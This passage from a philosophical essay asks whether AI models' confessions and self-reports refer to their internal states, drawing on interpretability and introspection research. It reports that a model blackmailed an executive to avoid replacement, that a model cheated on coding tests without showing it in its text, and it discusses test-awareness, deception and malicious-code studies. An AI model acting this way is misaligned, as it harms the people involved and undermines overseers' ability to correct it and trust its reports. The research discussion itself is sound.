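The same directions affect what the model does. In one test, the assistant learns that it will soon be replaced and that the executive in charge is having an affair. An early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed him in 22% of runs. When Sofroniew and colleagues added the "desperate" direction, the rate rose to 72%, and subtracting it lowered the rate to zero. They warn against dismissing such states as "just" character simulation, because the model does its work by acting as the assistant. If the character's states determine which emails the model sends, then the character's act and the model's act seem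 to be the same event, described in two ways.

### Asking a model about an inserted concept

If a model has only learned to produce the words "I deceived you", its internal states should not affect how it describes itself. Lindsey (2026) tested this in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* by changing the internal states of several Claude models. For each of 50 words, he recorded a model's activations just before it answered "Tell me about" that word, then subtracted the average activations for other words. He told the model that researchers could inject thoughts into it, added the resulting pattern for one word to the activations in a single layer, and asked whether it detected anything.

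An answer counted as a success only if it was coherent, reported a thought before naming it, and named the right concept. The order matters because a model that had already written "ocean" could infer the influence from its own words. The table gives results for Claude Opus 4.1, which, along with Opus 4, performed best.

| Condition | Result |
|---|---|
| Concept inserted at the best layer and strength | Success in about 20% of trials |
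| Nothing inserted | No false reports in 100 trials |
| Concept inserted during unrelated yes-or-no questions | No increase in "yes" answers |
| Concept inserted, with an invitation to name any concept if none is detected | Detection in 18% of 50 trials |
| Random pattern inserted at much greater strength | Detection in 9 of 100 trials |
| Concept inserted, with only the question whether anything is unusual | 2 suggestive answers in 50 |

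The unrelated questions rule out that inserted patterns simply make the model say yes. The invitation to name any concept tests whether the model claims to detect a thought only to get a chance to mention the inserted concept. The model still usually failed. In one answer, after Lindsey inserted "ocean", it denied detecting anything and added that the ocean was calm.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) uses a similar prompt, which tells the model that half the trials are controls. In 200 such trials, a model with Opus 4.1's success rate would correctly report about 20 of the 100 inserted concepts. If it denied detecting anything in the other 180 trials, 80 of those denials, or 44%, would be wrong. If confessions worked the same way, a confession would be much stronger evidence than a denial.

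Opus 4.1 did best with abstract nouns, including "betrayal". But inserting "betrayal" doesn't make a model betray anyone, so a model that names it is reporting which concept is active, not anything it did. Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to conduct. He asked the model what word came to mind as it read a sentence, wrote an unrelated word such as "bread" into its reply, and then asked whether it had meant to say that. It usually said the word was an accident. When he also inserted the concept "bread" while the model read the sentence, it more often claimed to have meant the word and made up a reason. Inserting the concept only after the reply did not have this effect.

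A confession of deception depends on this kind of report, since it implies that the model meant to mislead. Shkolnikov's guessing game showed that a model's later answer does not prove that it made a choice earlier. But when Lindsey altered a model's earlier state, its later answer changed.

### Trained habits and unspoken words

Models can also describe habits they acquired in training. Lindsey reports that Betley and colleagues (2025) trained models to make risky choices, and that the models then called themselves risk-seeking when asked how they decide between lotteries. The role-play reading can explain this, since a bold character would call itself bold. It less easily explains the results of a later study by Plunkett and colleagues, who trained GPT-4o and a smaller version to weigh the features of their options by randomly generated amounts. The models could report these weights accurately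 without seeing their own choices, even though no familiar character has those weights.

The evidence for an earlier claim about self-knowledge is weaker. In *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder and colleagues found that models trained to predict their own behaviour did so better than other models trained on the same data. Song and colleagues objected that models are generally good at predicting similar models, and they found no extra advantage when a model predicted itself. If they are right, a model could predict its own behaviour without special access to its internal states.

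Sofroniew and colleagues asked Claude to choose between pairs of activities and turned its choices into Elo ratings, as used in chess. Adding the "blissful" direction while the model processed an activity raised that activity's rating by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. So the preferences Claude reports depend on its internal states, although the experiment didn't test whether Claude could identify those states.

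A state can also affect a model's conduct without showing in the text it writes. Sofroniew and colleagues gave a model coding tasks whose tests it could not pass without cheating. It cheated about 70% of the time when they strongly added the "desperate" direction and about 5% when they subtracted it. In one transcript with the direction added, the model cheated but wrote nothing that sounded desperate. If it had explained its cheating by rereading that transcript, it would have missed the effect of the added direction.

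Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for internal states that a model is ready to put into words. They estimated how a small change in one layer affects what the model writes then or later:

*J* = average of ∂*f* / ∂*h*

Here *h* is the activations in the chosen layer, and *f* is the activations in the last layer, from which the model computes its next token. They averaged over many positions in a thousand prompts, so *J* captures what a state generally tends to make the model write. Applying *J* to the activations at a given moment and then running the model's usual last step gives each token in the vocabulary a score. When they asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect, "halfway" and "done" scored highly, though neither word was in the prompt or the answer.

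Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares these states to the thoughts people can describe and reason with, rather than the brain activity that adjusts their posture. One experiment suggests that the states affect conduct as well as words. Gurnee and colleagues trained a model to state ethical principles when someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. The model then behaved better even when nobody interrupted it, and removing the states the training had added largely undid the improvement.

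### Accuracy, acquaintance and reference

A model can describe itself correctly without acquaintance, Russell's term for direct awareness of a thing. Lindsey gives the example of a model that calls itself "a transformer-based language model" (a transformer is a common type of neural network). This is true, but the model may have learned it in training without examining anything inside itself. Lindsey therefore also requires that a report depend on the state it describes, and not only through text the model has already written.

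A report can meet these conditions without involving awareness. A fuel gauge, for example, depends on the fuel in the tank but isn't aware of it. Lindsey suggests that a model might detect inserted concepts with a mechanism that responds to activations unusual for the context. He also requires that the model represent its own state, for example as a thought about love, and not merely have an impulse to write "love", but he has only indirect evidence that models do this. A model that did would know its state through a representation, whereas acquaintance in Russell's sense is direct.

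None of this establishes that a model feels anything. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on subjective experience, and the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache discuss the group's findings in an outside commentary, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026). Locke's requirement that one be aware of one's own willing therefore remains unmet, though Hume doubted that such awareness gives even people an idea of power.

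A model's report about itself can refer even if it is mistaken. When Lindsey's model claimed that it had meant to write "bread", the claim could be false only if it was about what the model had meant. The frequent failures in these experiments are a good reason not to rely on a model's reports, but they don't show that the reports fail to refer.

A confession learned by rote can still refer to the model's conduct. Suppose the model misread the records and wrote "I deceived you" to a buyer, as it would have to any angry customer. If its words inherit their referents from English, the confession is a false statement about what it did to the buyer. Rote learning alone doesn't show that the sentence refers to nothing. That conclusion needs a further premise, such as Hattiangadi and Schoubye's claim that words have meaning only if the speaker has the right intentions.

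### Whether "deceive" applies to a model

If models cannot deceive, a model's confession that it deceived someone is false, even if its word "deceived" refers to deception. The verb in "The teapot deceived the cook" also refers to deception, although teapots cannot deceive anyone.

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers apply such words to models too readily. It compares research on "scheming", in which an AI system covertly pursues goals that people don't want it to have, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" when she saw a swan, and people took this as evidence that she could combine words creatively. But when the psychologist Herbert Terrace recorded all of another chimpanzee's sessions, he found that the trainers had been prompting the signs without realising it.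 Summerfield and colleagues see some of the same faults in work on scheming, including reliance on anecdotes, missing control conditions and descriptions of mental states that the results don't support.

One of their examples is a paper that concluded that models often know when someone is testing them, because they can tell transcripts of tests from ordinary conversations. But a program can sort indoor photographs from outdoor ones without knowing whether its own computer is indoors. In another study, a model wrote favourable comments for a car company and did not mention this when later asked to report unethical requests. The researchers called this spontaneous deception, but the model may not have classified the request as unethical.

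Summerfield and colleagues also doubt that a model can pretend, because pretending requires having an identity of one's own and keeping it separate from the assumed one. They compare a model to an actor whose performance as a gangster doesn't predict what he will do at home.

They do not rule out mental words altogether, and they allow that it may be reasonable to define mental states by their function. For deception, they require that the agent mislead another agent with false information while privately keeping an accurate representation of the facts. Researchers can test this condition, and Al Zami and colleagues did something close to that when they compared true and false denials of knowledge that used the same words.

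Sofroniew and colleagues use "functional emotions" to mean patterns of behaviour that are modelled on those of people with an emotion and that the model's representations of that emotion help cause. They do not claim that the model feels anything. "Deception" could be used in a similar functional sense, for cases where a system gives someone a false belief because this serves its goal, while keeping track of the truth. This use leaves out less than a functional use of "grief" would, because deceiving involves no particular feeling.

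So "deceive" can plausibly mean the same thing when applied to a person and to a model, as "fly" does when applied to a bird and to an aeroplane. Someone who thinks that models have no beliefs or intentions can accept this and conclude that claims about deceptive models are false. People may also draw inferences from the word that may not hold for models. They expect someone who cheats a customer to be untrustworthy elsewhere, but a model that deceives under one prompt may be honest under a slightly different one.

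In Anthropic's July 2026 research, Gurnee and colleagues report that "secretly" and "trick" scored highly in an Anthropic model that had been trained to misbehave and was disposed to write malicious code. They describe such results as "internal signatures" of a model's intentions. Because of the model's training, the result is not evidence that models become deceptive without such training. The method identifies states by the words they tend to produce, so a high score for "trick" doesn't establish that the model represented itself as tricking anyone. It might have been representing a familiar kind of program.

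Researchers could have the model write the same malicious code for a user who asked for a harmless program and for a teacher who asked for an example of malicious code. If "trick" scored highly only in the first case, the state would be more likely to concern the user's false belief. Researchers could then ask the model what it had done, with and without the state. If removing the state also removed "I tricked you" from the answer, but the model could still describe the code, that would be good evidence that its confession depended on a state that was present when it misled the user.
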